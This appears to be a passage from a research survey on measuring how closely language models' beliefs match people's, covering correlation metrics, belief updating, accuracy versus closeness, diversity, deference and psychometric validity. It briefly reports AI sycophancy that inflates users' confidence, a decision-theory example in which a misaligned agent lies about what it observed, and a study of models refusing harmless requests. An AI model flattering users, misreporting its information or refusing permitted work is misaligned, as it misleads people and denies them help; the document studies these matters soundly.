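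Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, measures this difference with a metric called self-correlation distance. It takes the correlation between the answers to every pair of questions, across people for the survey and across conversations for the model, and combines the gaps:

distance = √( Σ_jk (*r*_jk − *s*_jk)² )

Here *r*_jk is the correlation between questions *j* and *k* among people, and *s*_jk is the same correlation for the model. The published distances are too small to be plain sums over all 143 questions, so they seem to have been rescaled. They are useful only for comparison with each other.

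Libovický gave World Values Survey questions to four small models in English, German and Czech. Each conversation covered the whole questionnaire and counted as one respondent. The models gave scores either directly or after reasoning. The table compares their English answers with those of Americans. Surface distance is the average squared gap between mean answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Surface distance | Self-correlation distance |
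|---|---|---|
| Mistral, reasoning first | 0.022 | 1.62 |
| Mistral, score only | 0.041 | 1.17 |
| LLaMA 3, reasoning first | 0.059 | 1.29 |
| EuroLLM, score only | 0.059 | 1.56 |
| Qwen 2.5, reasoning first | 0.062 | 1.25 |
| LLaMA 3, score only | 0.073 | 1.26 |
| Qwen 2.5, score only | 0.074 | 2.13 |
| EuroLLM, reasoning first | 0.125 | 1.74 |
| People in five other countries | 0.009 to 0.046 | 0.78 to 0.95 |

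When Mistral reasoned before answering, its average answers were closer to Americans' than Iranians' or Chinese people's are. But the links between its answers resembled those in Americans' answers much less than the links in Iranians' or Chinese people's answers do. Libovický concludes that the set-ups that best match people's average answers are often the worst at matching the links between them.

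The figures support the weaker conclusion that a good surface match is a poor guide to structure. The set-up with the second-best surface match has the best structure in the table, and the one with the worst structure has nearly the worst surface match. Libovický reports a correlation of −0.39 between the two distances across all languages and countries, but this seems to cover only two of the four models. The correlations for individual models were −0.66 for Mistral, −0.37 for LLaMA 3, 0.12 for Qwen and 0.28 for EuroLLM.

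Sampling error inflates self-correlation distance, as it does single-question distances. With 100 conversations, the correlation between two unrelated answers is typically off by about 0.1. A fair baseline would compare people with an equally small sample of other people.

Larger and newer models also exaggerate the links between opinions, at least when they play assigned characters. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gave three models the demographic and political profiles of real Americans. The models' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as people's. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in people's. GPT-6.1-Sol exaggerated the most, but it answered each questionnaire in one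 go, which may have made its answers more consistent than those of the two open models.

On one survey, correcting the distribution of answers to each question still left the correlations between unrelated issues at 1.54 times the human level for Qwen3.8-27B and 2.43 times for Gemma 4. None of the single-question metrics in the earlier sections would have detected this remaining error.

Making the answers more random lowers the correlations by making each answer less reliable, not by weakening the underlying link between opinions. If two opinions have an underlying correlation of 0.6 and each answer has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.3. A model whose opinions are too strongly linked can therefore still match a human correlation of 0.3 if its answers are also too erratic. When Bang and colleagues tried higher randomness, invented life stories and instructions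 to be diverse on Qwen, its answers were only 33% to 59% as repeatable as those of people who took the same survey twice, ten days apart.

The paper's own method gives each simulated person lasting quirks, such as being more conservative on taxes than others in the same party. On that survey, it reduced Qwen's correlation error to 1.68 while being nearly as repeatable as people. The error was 2.24 to 2.54 for other methods adjusted to be about as repeatable as people, and 1.10 between two groups of people. Researchers who use self-correlation distance should therefore report repeatability with it.

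Models may capture these links more accurately than their simulated answers suggest. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma (2025) found that GPT-4o could reproduce the correlations between people's attitudes, even on very different topics, when asked to predict them. Simulating individuals seems to make models exaggerate patterns that they otherwise capture fairly well. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), two models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the answers expected from people's characteristics, compared with 0.44 for people's real answers. But the models' answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the people they were imitating.

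When simulated answers exaggerate the links between attitudes, researchers can draw false conclusions about people. *Plausible but Not Valid* tested whether one workplace attitude affects another through a third. The simulated answers showed statistically significant effects on four of seven paths where the human data showed none.

### How beliefs move

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* directly compares how beliefs change in people and in LLMs. In the original experiment, people rated how strongly they believed a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, from 0 to 4. They then saw other participants' ratings, could revise their own, and chose whom to follow in later rounds. Twelve open models repeated these steps as "digital twins" of 341 participants, using each participant's demographic details and personality scores. Three rounds per participant gave 1,023 comparisons.

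The models' initial beliefs were far from people's. Their Wasserstein distance from the human ratings ranged from 0.28 to 1.40, compared with 0.06 between two random halves of the human sample. The highest correlation between a model's initial ratings and those of its human counterparts was 0.31. Models that reason before answering believed the statements less than people did; their average rating was about 1.5, compared with 2.3 for people. Two thirds of the statements were false, so these models may have recognised falsehoods that their characters would have believed.

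The paper measures social influence as the correlation between how far others' average rating is from your initial rating and how far you then move your rating. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, and significantly higher for eight of them. The paper concludes that models conform more than people do.

But this measure can't separate conformity from randomness, because your initial rating is part of both quantities being correlated. If you start too high, the others will be below you, and your next rating will probably be lower whether or not you looked at theirs. Someone who ignored five other participants and picked both ratings at random would have a social influence of about 0.6, which is higher than any of the models scored. The researchers also set the models to answer with extra randomness. A control group of models that rate each statement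 twice without seeing anyone else's rating would show how much of the change in ratings is random.

Another problem is that each twin revised its own initial rating rather than the person's. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by giving six models the real initial opinions of 391 people in Britain, who had read Reddit comments on three topics and then reconsidered. Given these starting points, five of the six models showed no systematic lean in either direction. But all six took neutral positions too often, changed their views more often than people but by smaller amounts, and failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them.

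An average change would hide the difference in how often people and models change their beliefs. If one person in ten moves by four points, the average change is 0.4 points, the same as if four in ten move by one point. Metrics of belief change should separately report how often beliefs change and how far they move.

### The same evidence, opposite directions

Bayes' rule shows why two believers with the same credence can react differently to the same news. It says that

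new odds = old odds × Pr(report if the claim is true) / Pr(report if the claim is false)

Suppose a person and a model both have a credence of 0.5 that a new dam will flood nearby farms, so their odds are 1. An official then announces that it will. The person thinks the official would say this with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it weren't, so the person's odds rise to 4, a credence of 0.8. The model assigns probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 instead, treating the official as someone who tends to mislead the public, so its odds fall to ¼, a credence of 0.2. If a second official independently makes the same announcement, and each trusts this official as much as the first, their credences become 0.94 and 0.06.

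Oktar and colleagues use a similar example about climate change to show that such polarisation can be rational. A distance of 0 before the announcement therefore doesn't predict the distance afterwards. Researchers could detect the problem in advance by asking people and the model how likely the source would be to make the statement if it were true, and how likely if it were false.

Bayes' rule also suggests that changes in log-odds (the logit used earlier) are a better way to compare updates from different starting points. Someone who moves from 0.5 to 0.8 and a model that moves from 0.9 to 0.97 have both multiplied their odds by about 4, so they gave the evidence about the same weight, although one moved by 30 points and the other by 7. Like the geometric mean of the odds, this measure doesn't work for credences of exactly 0 or 1.

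### What it costs to reach agreement

If a person and an AI start with different beliefs, they could talk until they agree. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, works out how much information they would have to exchange. The analysis starts from their priors, which are the probabilities each gives to every possible state of the world before the conversation. Prior distance is the smallest total change that would give them a common prior:

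ν = min over *p* of (‖*x*₁ − *p*‖₁ + ‖*x*₂ − *p*‖₁)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two priors, *p* is a candidate common prior, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute gaps over all states. If each agent has a single prior, ν is the sum of the absolute gaps between them, which is twice the total variation distance. For example, if a person gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to a dam flooding no farms, some farms and all farms, and an AI gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the prior distance is 0.3 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.6.

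In the framework, *N* agents discuss *M* tasks, each with *D* possible states and a quantity between 0 and 1 to estimate, such as how good an outcome is. The agents send messages and update by Bayes' rule. They agree when, for every task and every pair of agents, the two agents' expected values for the quantity differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ. The table shows the minimum number of bits they need to exchange to agree in the worst case, up to a constant factor.

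| Assumption about the exchange | Minimum number of bits |
|---|---|
| Any method of communicating | *MN*² log(1/ε) |
| The agents' final beliefs are no further apart than their priors | *MN*² (ν + log(1/ε)) |
| Each bit changes likelihoods by a limited factor, and the agents first build a common prior in a particular way | *MN*² (*D*ν + log(1/ε)) |

For one person and one AI, increasing the number of tasks from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the minimum by ten, while tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it. Increasing the number of agents from two to ten multiplies it by 25. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, and that developers should seek agreement on a few objectives and focus on the situations that matter most for safety.

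Prior distance makes a large difference only where *D* multiplies it. If 20 yes-or-no facts matter to a task, *D*, the number of possible states, is 2²⁰, or about a million. With a prior distance of 0.1, *D*ν is about 105,000, while log₂(1/ε) is under 7 for a tolerance of 0.01. The bound containing *D*ν also requires conditions on how the agents' information overlaps, so it doesn't cover every conversation.

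Nayebi proves that fully rational agents with unlimited computing power will still reach agreement, after a number of messages that grows in proportion to *D*, plus a term that doesn't depend on *D*. Agents with limited computing power can do far worse. If they learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, a prior distance of 0.001 that comes from one rare event can take at least on the order of 1,000 samples to detect.

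These bounds describe the hardest cases, and a typical disagreement may take much less communication to settle. They also assume that people update by Bayes' rule, which people often don't. Departing from Bayes' rule can sometimes make agreement easier, although Nayebi argues that the framework is a best case and that real people and noisy conversations can only make agreement harder. For example, someone who simply adopts the AI's estimate needs only about log₂(1/ε) bits per task, however far apart the two priors were. The two would then agree without the person having contributed anything, so the amount of communication needed for agreement is a poor measure of how well two believers understand each other.

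Prior distance is also hard to measure. A complete prior over 20 yes-or-no claims contains over a million probabilities, too many for any survey to collect. Self-correlation distance needs only 190 correlations, but these show which beliefs go together across a population, not how one person would revise one belief after learning about another. To find that out, researchers could ask conditional questions, such as how likely the dam is to flood farms if the official's report is wrong. Covering every ordered pair of claims would take 380 such questions, which is feasible if each person answers a random few and the model answers them all.

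## When matching people conflicts with being right

Suppose a claim is true and people's average credence in it is 0.6. Two more imaginary models, K and L, have credences of 0.9 and 0.3. The squared error is the square of the difference between a credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one.

| | Credence in the true claim | Distance from people | Squared error |
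|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Model K | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Model L | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.49 |

Model K is much better informed than people and Model L is much worse informed, but a closeness score doesn't distinguish them. A model that copied people exactly would score better on closeness than either, even though its squared error against the truth would be 16 times K's. Training both models to match people would make L more accurate and K less accurate.

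A little algebra shows what the distance leaves out. If *m* is the model's credence, *h* is people's and *t* is the truth, then

(*m* − *t*)² = (*h* − *t*)² + (*m* − *h*)² + 2(*m* − *h*)(*h* − *t*)

The model's squared error equals people's squared error, plus the squared distance between the model and people, plus a term that is negative when the model differs from people in the direction of the truth. This last term is −0.24 for K and +0.24 for L.

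If a model's departures from people's beliefs are unrelated to people's mistakes, the last term averages to zero over many questions, and distance from people adds to the model's error. For example, a model with K's credence in 50 of 100 such claims and L's in the other 50 has an average squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.16 for people. Distance is therefore a reasonable warning sign unless the model has a record of correcting people on the subject in question.

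### The statistical case against imitation

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, object to fitting AI systems to observed human behaviour during training. They worry that the model will absorb biases in the observations, which are then hard to separate from what it learned elsewhere. Measuring closeness doesn't change a model, so the objection applies fully only when developers use the score to shape one. Their arguments are about behaviour in general, and some are stronger than others when applied to beliefs.

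One argument is about selection. For a belief metric, this is mostly the problem that some people don't answer surveys. Rodemann and colleagues also argue more broadly, borrowing from physics, that humans can observe only what creatures like us can observe, so human judgements are a biased sample of what there is to know. That bias is not a flaw in a metric of people's beliefs, but a survey contains only questions somebody thought to ask, so a good score is not evidence of how well an AI system matches people on other questions.

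Omitted variables are more troublesome. Rodemann and colleagues mean personal characteristics that researchers can't record, whose omission can make age or sex look more important than they are. With beliefs, the missing variable is often the evidence each person has seen. Suppose 40% of people have read an engineer's report on a dam and have a credence of 0.9 that it will flood nearby farms, while the rest have a credence of 0.4. The average is 0.6. Model K's credence of 0.9 is 0.3 above that average but matches the credence of everyone who has read the report. Asking respondents what they have read would reveal this.

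The argument that applies best to beliefs is reflexivity, meaning that people react to the systems researchers build from observations of people. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that AI advice made people's choices more alike overall, even though the AI's tendency to agree with each person pushed their choices apart. Choices converged more when the AI raised more objective facts, so some of the convergence may have come from learning.

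*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a case with no learning. An AI supplies examples that fit the user's hypothesis, and the user treats them as independent evidence. A user who starts with a credence of 0.6 and thinks each example is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true will reach 0.92 after three examples, even though the AI would have found three examples whether or not the hypothesis was true. If the AI also expresses the user's confidence at each step, its closeness score would be perfect throughout the conversation.

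Rodemann and colleagues instead recommend prescriptive alignment, in which developers fit a system to explicit axioms. They point out that people who prefer *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* generally agree that they should prefer *x* to *z*, yet often choose otherwise. A system that imitated their choices would copy the inconsistency. For credences, developers could use the axioms of probability. But credences can satisfy these axioms and still be badly wrong, so beliefs should also be judged by their accuracy.

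The paper's case study is weak evidence about beliefs. It compares two ways of choosing words from GPT2-XL, an old language model. One method produced text that was statistically closer to human writing (87.2 against 82.8 on a standard measure), but human judges found the other method's text more coherent 66% of the time. Because the case study treats human judgments as the standard, the result counts against one measure of human-likeness, not against consulting people.

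Rodemann and colleagues also accept alignment after training, in which people inspect a finished system and correct what they find wrong. A developer could apply this to beliefs by training a model for accuracy, then comparing its beliefs with people's and investigating the largest differences. Using the measured distance to choose which questions to check seems better than using it to grade the model, though someone would still have to find out whether the model or people are right.

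### Where AI has moved ahead

In some subjects, imitating people would hold an AI system back. Rodemann and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without human games and became stronger than a version trained on them. Its unusual moves don't count against it, because Go players are judged by whether they win.

Mathematics provides a similar test, because AI systems have recently settled long-standing open questions with proofs that a computer can check step by step. Suppose mathematicians have an average credence of 0.9 in a conjecture, and an AI finds a counterexample. The AI's credence is now 0, so its distance from earlier human opinion is 0.9. But its squared error is 0, while the mathematicians' is 0.81. The distance isn't a fault in the model, and it will disappear without any change to the model once the mathematicians have checked the counterexample.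 Researchers who publish a distance should therefore state whether the people surveyed had seen the model's evidence.

Few subjects have a proof checker, and agreement among models is a poor substitute because models often share mistakes. If several models disagree with people in the same way, the models may all be wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on another, at least about double the rate expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common.

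In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

### Agreement without accuracy

Models agree even more when they can read each other's answers. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models. Three copies of each model answered questions separately, then debated for three rounds. In a control condition, the copies reconsidered their answers for just as long without seeing each other's. Debate raised accuracy by about one point or less compared with a majority vote on the first answers, but unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than in the control condition.

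They also estimated how many independent opinions three agents are worth:

*n* = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. The three agents count as three independent opinions if ρ is 0, and as one if they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds on questions that had initially divided them, the debating agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 opinions, so their unanimity was hardly better evidence than one agent's answer. Agents in the control condition counted as 1.70 to 2.10.

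More agreement can also mean both more right answers and more wrong ones. In one setting in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), changing how prompts described the agents' relationships raised the rate of consensus from 33.8% to 76.9%. The share of those consensuses that were correct fell from 66.9% to 58.4%. Someone who trusted every consensus would therefore get a right answer in about 45% of cases instead of 23%, and a wrong one in 32% instead of 11%.

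Accuracy clearly fell as agreement rose among the four search agents that Farr and colleagues simulated. The table shows results for searches that succeeded when three agents reached the target.

| When agents send messages | Average divergence | Average probability given to the target's cell | Successful searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 0.006 | 0.657 | 62.9% |
| Only when their own uncertainty has clearly changed | 0.045 | 0.711 | 69.5% |

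When agents share their beliefs constantly, one agent's early mistake spreads to the others, and when they repeat it back, it looks like confirmation. But agents did much worse without any messages, succeeding in only 11.7% of searches.

### Questions with no settled answer

On contested questions, nobody can calculate a squared error, and agreement itself may be harmful. Suppose people's credences in a disputed historical claim range from 0.2 to 0.9 and average 0.6. A model tells everyone 0.6, and they all adopt it. The model's distance from the average was already 0, and its mean distance from individuals has now fallen to 0. Alignment is perfect by both measures, but nobody is left to argue for the other views. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, draw on a tradition in philosophy of science that values such disagreement because it exposes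 errors that people who think alike would miss.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the variety of claims that 27 language models make about 155 topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall. They collected 1.7 million responses, used a model to break them into 70 million claims, and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. Their measure of diversity is exp(*H*), where *H* is the entropy of the groups' shares of the claims, calculated with natural logarithms. It equals the number of groups if they are all the same size, and is lower if a few dominate. For example, four groups with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give a diversity of about 3.6.

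Diversity rose over three years in every model family except Qwen. The most diverse model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, compared with 3,110 for the top 40 Google results on each topic. Letting models consult web pages raised their diversity considerably. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. For five of eight countries, models' claims about national topics reflected the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language edition.

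These figures don't show how well models represent opposing views. Wright and colleagues didn't check whether the claims were true, so an invented claim raises the diversity score as much as a true one, and smaller models may score higher partly because they make more mistakes. Different claims can also belong to the same view. For example, ten uncontroversial facts about the Berlin Wall raise the score without adding a rival interpretation of why it fell.

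Kirsten and colleagues count only valid answers, which avoids the problem with false claims. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but in ten attempts, the models they tested gave only Euclid's. When asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, models named about 6% of those on a Wikipedia list, most often Einstein. All of these answers would pass an accuracy test. Many users need only one good proof, but harm arises when millions of people get the same one.

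Some evidence suggests that people's opinions converge too. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) argues on conceptual grounds that relying on similar AI systems could make large populations' beliefs more alike. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) had groups discuss contested policies, including police-style facial recognition and work requirements for Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. Discussion narrowed the gap between the most extreme opinions in each group, most of all among people who had prepared with an AI that guided their reflection. Individuals' total change of opinion was about the same with or without the AI. The paper acknowledges that changes after reflection could come from better thinking or from the AI steering people.

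### Repairs and their limits

The simplest fix is to report a model's accuracy alongside its distance from human beliefs, which distinguishes Model K from Model L. Researchers should also report how often a model is closer to the truth than people are when the two disagree, because an average can hide that a model is more accurate than people on half the questions and less accurate on the rest. Both measures should be the minimum for factual questions, but they can't be calculated for contested questions, or for forecasts until the outcome is known.

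Another option is to score closeness only on questions that people are competent to answer. If people have a credence of 0.95 in a true claim, a model within 0.05 of them has a squared error of at most 0.01. But closeness is then almost the same as accuracy, so the score adds little to an accuracy score. It also leaves out shared misconceptions, such as those found with the Gapminder questions, and somebody has to decide which questions qualify.

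Comparing AI beliefs with those of experts or an informed public sets a higher standard, but the comparison still fails wherever the AI is more accurate than the reference group. If experts have a credence of 0.8 in a true claim, models with credences of 0.9 and 0.7 are equally far from the experts, even though the first model is more accurate.

A more promising approach is to measure whether people can follow and check a model's reasons for disagreeing with them. Researchers could show competent readers the reasons, give them time and sources, and record which of the disputed claims they accept. The test would also need false claims with equally fluent reasons, to show whether the reasons help readers tell correct claims from false ones.

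Showing a model's reasoning may itself encourage deference. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that it leads people to see the model as an intellectual superior. The displayed reasoning may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. In 49% to 65% of the cases where a debating agent changed its answer in Batra and colleagues' study, the new answer was predictable before the agent had written any reasoning, compared with 13% to 35% in the control condition. A reason written afterwards can still be sound, so readers can check it on its merits, but it is poor evidence about what the model will do next.

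Some correct departures from human beliefs will also fail the test because nobody can understand why they are correct. A person can confirm that a computer has checked a million-line proof, and that the proof establishes the right statement, without understanding why the statement is true. A model that detects a disease in a scan may produce no explanation.

### When to adopt a better-informed system's credence

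Someone who can't check the reasons for a system's credence still has to decide whether to adopt it. A natural rule, which philosophers call Reflection, is to adopt an expert's credence exactly. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why this rule fails for experts who are unsure of their own expertise. If you suppose that a particular set of credences is the expert's, you are certain, under that supposition, that it is the expert's. An expert who has those credences but is unsure of their own expertise isn't certain of this, so you can't share all of their credences.

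Dorst and colleagues propose a weaker rule, Total Trust. If you learn that the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least some number, your own estimate should be at least that number. They prove that you follow this rule exactly when you prefer to make every decision with the expert's credences instead of your own, and exactly when you expect the expert to be more accurate than you on any reasonable measure.

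Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and learns that Model K's is 0.9. If 90% of the claims to which K gives 0.9 turn out true, and the person has no other relevant information, adopting K's credence halves their expected squared error from 0.18 to 0.09. If only 60% turn out true, it is better to stay at 0.6. Whether to adopt K's credence therefore depends on K's record on that kind of question. The distance between the two credences can't settle this, since Model L's credence is just as far from the person's.

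You can trust an expert without matching their credence. *Local Trust*, a blog post based on the same theory, gives the example of a weather forecaster, Alice. You are 40% confident that it will rain, but you would rather bet using her credence than your own. When you learn that she is 75% confident, you move to 70%, because you know she is slightly overconfident at that level. You have deferred to her sensibly, and your credences still differ by five points. Your trust also covers only the weather, so it gives you no reason to follow her views on share prices.

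Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether an AI system's verdict should replace a person's own reasons or be added to them. The argument for replacement is that when the system has the better record, people who mix in their own judgement will usually be less accurate. Lange prefers adding, partly because people who stop using their own judgement lose the ability to notice errors. He thinks people should defer by default, but reconsider when the question is outside the area where the system has been validated, there are signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or they have evidence the system probably didn't consider.

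Adding your reasons to the system's can count them twice if the system has already used them. Suppose that you and the system both started at 0.5, and your evidence moved you to 0.6 while the system's moved it to 0.9. If the two sets of evidence are independent, multiplying the odds gives 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, a credence of 0.93. If the system's evidence already included yours, the combined credence is still 0.9.

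All of this assumes that the system's aims don't matter. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) consider the case where they do in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a person should let an agent make every kind of decision only if the two are almost perfectly aligned. The agent must prefer one action to another whenever the person would after learning the agent's beliefs and aims. A well-informed agent with different aims can still be worth using for a narrower set of decisions.

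In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it shut and get nothing. She expects 2 from opening it. Bob is better informed because he sees one of the two values that aren't in the box. But he chooses in his own interest, and opening the box gives him either 4 more than Alice or 3 less. Each is equally likely, and he knows which applies before he chooses. If Alice lets him decide, she can expect only 1.92. If he shared her aims, she could expect 2.33.

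In another example, Alice would leave every box shut, and Bob charges $50 to decide for her. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should pay, but their score is a poor guide here because Bob's decisions are worth only about $23 to her on average. Paying him leaves her about $27 worse off. Closeness of beliefs doesn't determine whether she should delegate either. In a third example, Bob has the same beliefs and aims as Alice, and she still gains by delegating because he has access to better boxes.

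Alice could also use Bob's information without giving him the decision. In the first example, if he honestly told her which value he had seen, she could expect the full 2.33. But his report can also be unreliable if his aims differ from hers. When Bob gets 4 more than Alice from an open box and has seen the 8, she would leave the box shut if he told the truth, so he does better by telling her he saw the 3.

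## Testing whether a metric measures what it claims

A metric of epistemic alignment can measure something else, such as how well a model handles multiple-choice questions, even if its formula is sensible and its reference group is suitable. Psychologists face the same problem with questionnaires, and AI researchers have borrowed many of their tests for it.

| Test | What the researcher does | What counts as failure |
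|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Scores the same models again in fresh conversations | The models come out in a different order |
| Stability | Rewords the questions and reverses the options | Models change their answers much more than people do |
| Noise ceiling | Compares two random halves of the human sample | The halves differ from each other as much as the models differ from people |
| Coverage | Lists the areas the metric should cover, then leaves out one at a time | A single area decides which model ranks first |
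| Convergence | Compares the scores with another measure of the same thing | The correlation is weak, even after allowing for noise |
| Discrimination | Compares the scores with capability and verbal style | The scores follow these as closely as they follow other measures of epistemic alignment |
| Positive control | Trains a model to hold a known belief | The score doesn't move, or neutral training moves it just as much |

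Researchers should set the exact thresholds before they see any results, because it is easy to find an excuse for a bad result afterwards.

### Asking again and asking differently

Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that isn't noise. To estimate it, a researcher can score the same models on two random halves of the questions and calculate the correlation *r* between the two sets of scores. Half a test is noisier than a whole one, so the Spearman–Brown formula projects the result to the full length:

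reliability = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

A correlation of 0.60 between the halves gives a reliability of 0.75.

Repeating a test in the same form shows only how much a model's answers vary at random. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked 25 models about their own habits, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. The models answered each question 30 times, and their scores hardly changed from run to run (correlations of at least 0.965). Some questions asked how far the model agreed with a statement, while others described a situation and offered four responses. But the models' rankings on the two kinds of question were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

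People also change their answers when someone rewords a question, so a fair test compares models with people. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and had 150 Americans answer both the original and reworded questions. Most models were about as consistent as the people. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced the models' consistency far more than rewording did. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, compared with the 20% expected from choosing at random among five options.

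Averaging over both orders of the answer options cancels out a preference for the first option, but the model may still have no stable answer. Researchers should therefore also report how many answers stay the same when the order is reversed.

The format in which a model states its confidence can also affect the measurement. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five small Qwen2.5 models with three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. The researchers had decided in advance that the formats should correlate at 0.60 or more, but the correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25.

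The correlation is weak partly because 87% of the confidence ratings were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation to correlate. But the models' choices to answer or pass also contradicted their stated confidence. A right answer gained 1 point and a wrong one lost 2, so at 90% confidence, answering has an expected gain of 0.7 points. Yet models declined to answer in 27% of the cases where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

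### The best score a model could reach

Even a perfect model can't match noisy human data exactly. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, measured this limit in a survey of Baltimore and its surrounding county. They gave GPT-4.1 the characteristics and earlier answers of 1,271 residents and had it predict answers to 22 new questions. They registered the predictions before anyone had answered those questions, so the model couldn't have memorised the results.

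After 1,161 people had responded, the researchers ranked the questions by average answer, by how much answers varied, and by the differences between groups. They compared these rankings with the model's, then split the respondents into random halves 1,000 times to see how well the halves agreed.

| Questions ranked by | Correlation between two halves of the sample | Expected correlation for a perfect model | GPT-4.1's correlation |
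|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Variation in answers | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| City compared with county | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Black compared with white residents | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Full-time workers compared with unemployed people | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Conservatives compared with liberals | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

The first column of figures, which Bafna and colleagues treat as the ceiling, is too low because it compares two noisy halves with each other. A perfect model has no noise of its own, so its expected correlation with the full sample is the square root of the sample's reliability. For conservatives and liberals, the Spearman–Brown formula turns 0.35 into a reliability of 0.52, whose square root is 0.72. The second column applies this calculation to each row. The results are approximate because the formulas assume ordinary correlations and these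 are rank correlations.

After the correction, GPT-4.1 still had some room to improve on differences between city and county, where it had seemed to reach the ceiling. Noisy data also explain less of its failure on political differences than the figure of 0.35 suggests.

Other papers use "ceiling" to mean either the reliability or its square root. The ceiling of 0.90 in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) appears to be a square root, since 0.90 squared is 0.81 and the paper attributes about a fifth of the variation to noise. The ceiling of 0.92 in *The Grounding Gap* (2026) is the projected reliability. Researchers should state which one they report.

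A metric that counts how often a model agrees with individual people needs another kind of ceiling. If people split 60 to 40 on a question, no single answer can agree with more than 60% of them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) calculates such a ceiling by scoring the human majority's answer in place of the model's.

### Whether the questions cover the subject

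A metric can be very reliable and still leave out much of what it is supposed to measure. Suppose one model has alignment scores of 0.9 on science, 0.9 on history and 0.5 on religion, while another has 0.8 on all three. The second model has the higher average (0.80 compared with 0.77), but without the religion questions the first scores higher (0.9 compared with 0.8). Researchers can check whether a ranking depends on one area by leaving out each area in turn. This won't reveal an area that nobody thought to include, so they should list the areas before writing the questions.

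Researchers can also check whether they have put each question in the right category. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, wrote 576 short replies, each meant to express one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or being lovable. Nine clinically trained raters sorted the replies without seeing the intended belief and were right 79.5% of the time on average, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Raters could check in the same way whether survey questions are correctly labelled as questions of fact or not, and researchers should drop or rewrite any question that raters can't place.

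### Comparing qualities and methods in one table

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced the multitrait–multimethod table in 1959. It shows every correlation between measurements of at least two qualities, each measured by at least two methods. For example, researchers could test 40 models for accuracy and for closeness to the public's beliefs, measuring each quality with multiple-choice questions and with written answers that human readers score.

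| | Closeness, choice | Accuracy, choice | Closeness, written | Accuracy, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness, choice | (0.81) | | | |
| Accuracy, choice | 0.35 | (0.90) | | |
| Closeness, written | 0.40 | 0.10 | (0.64) | |
| Accuracy, written | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | (0.81) |

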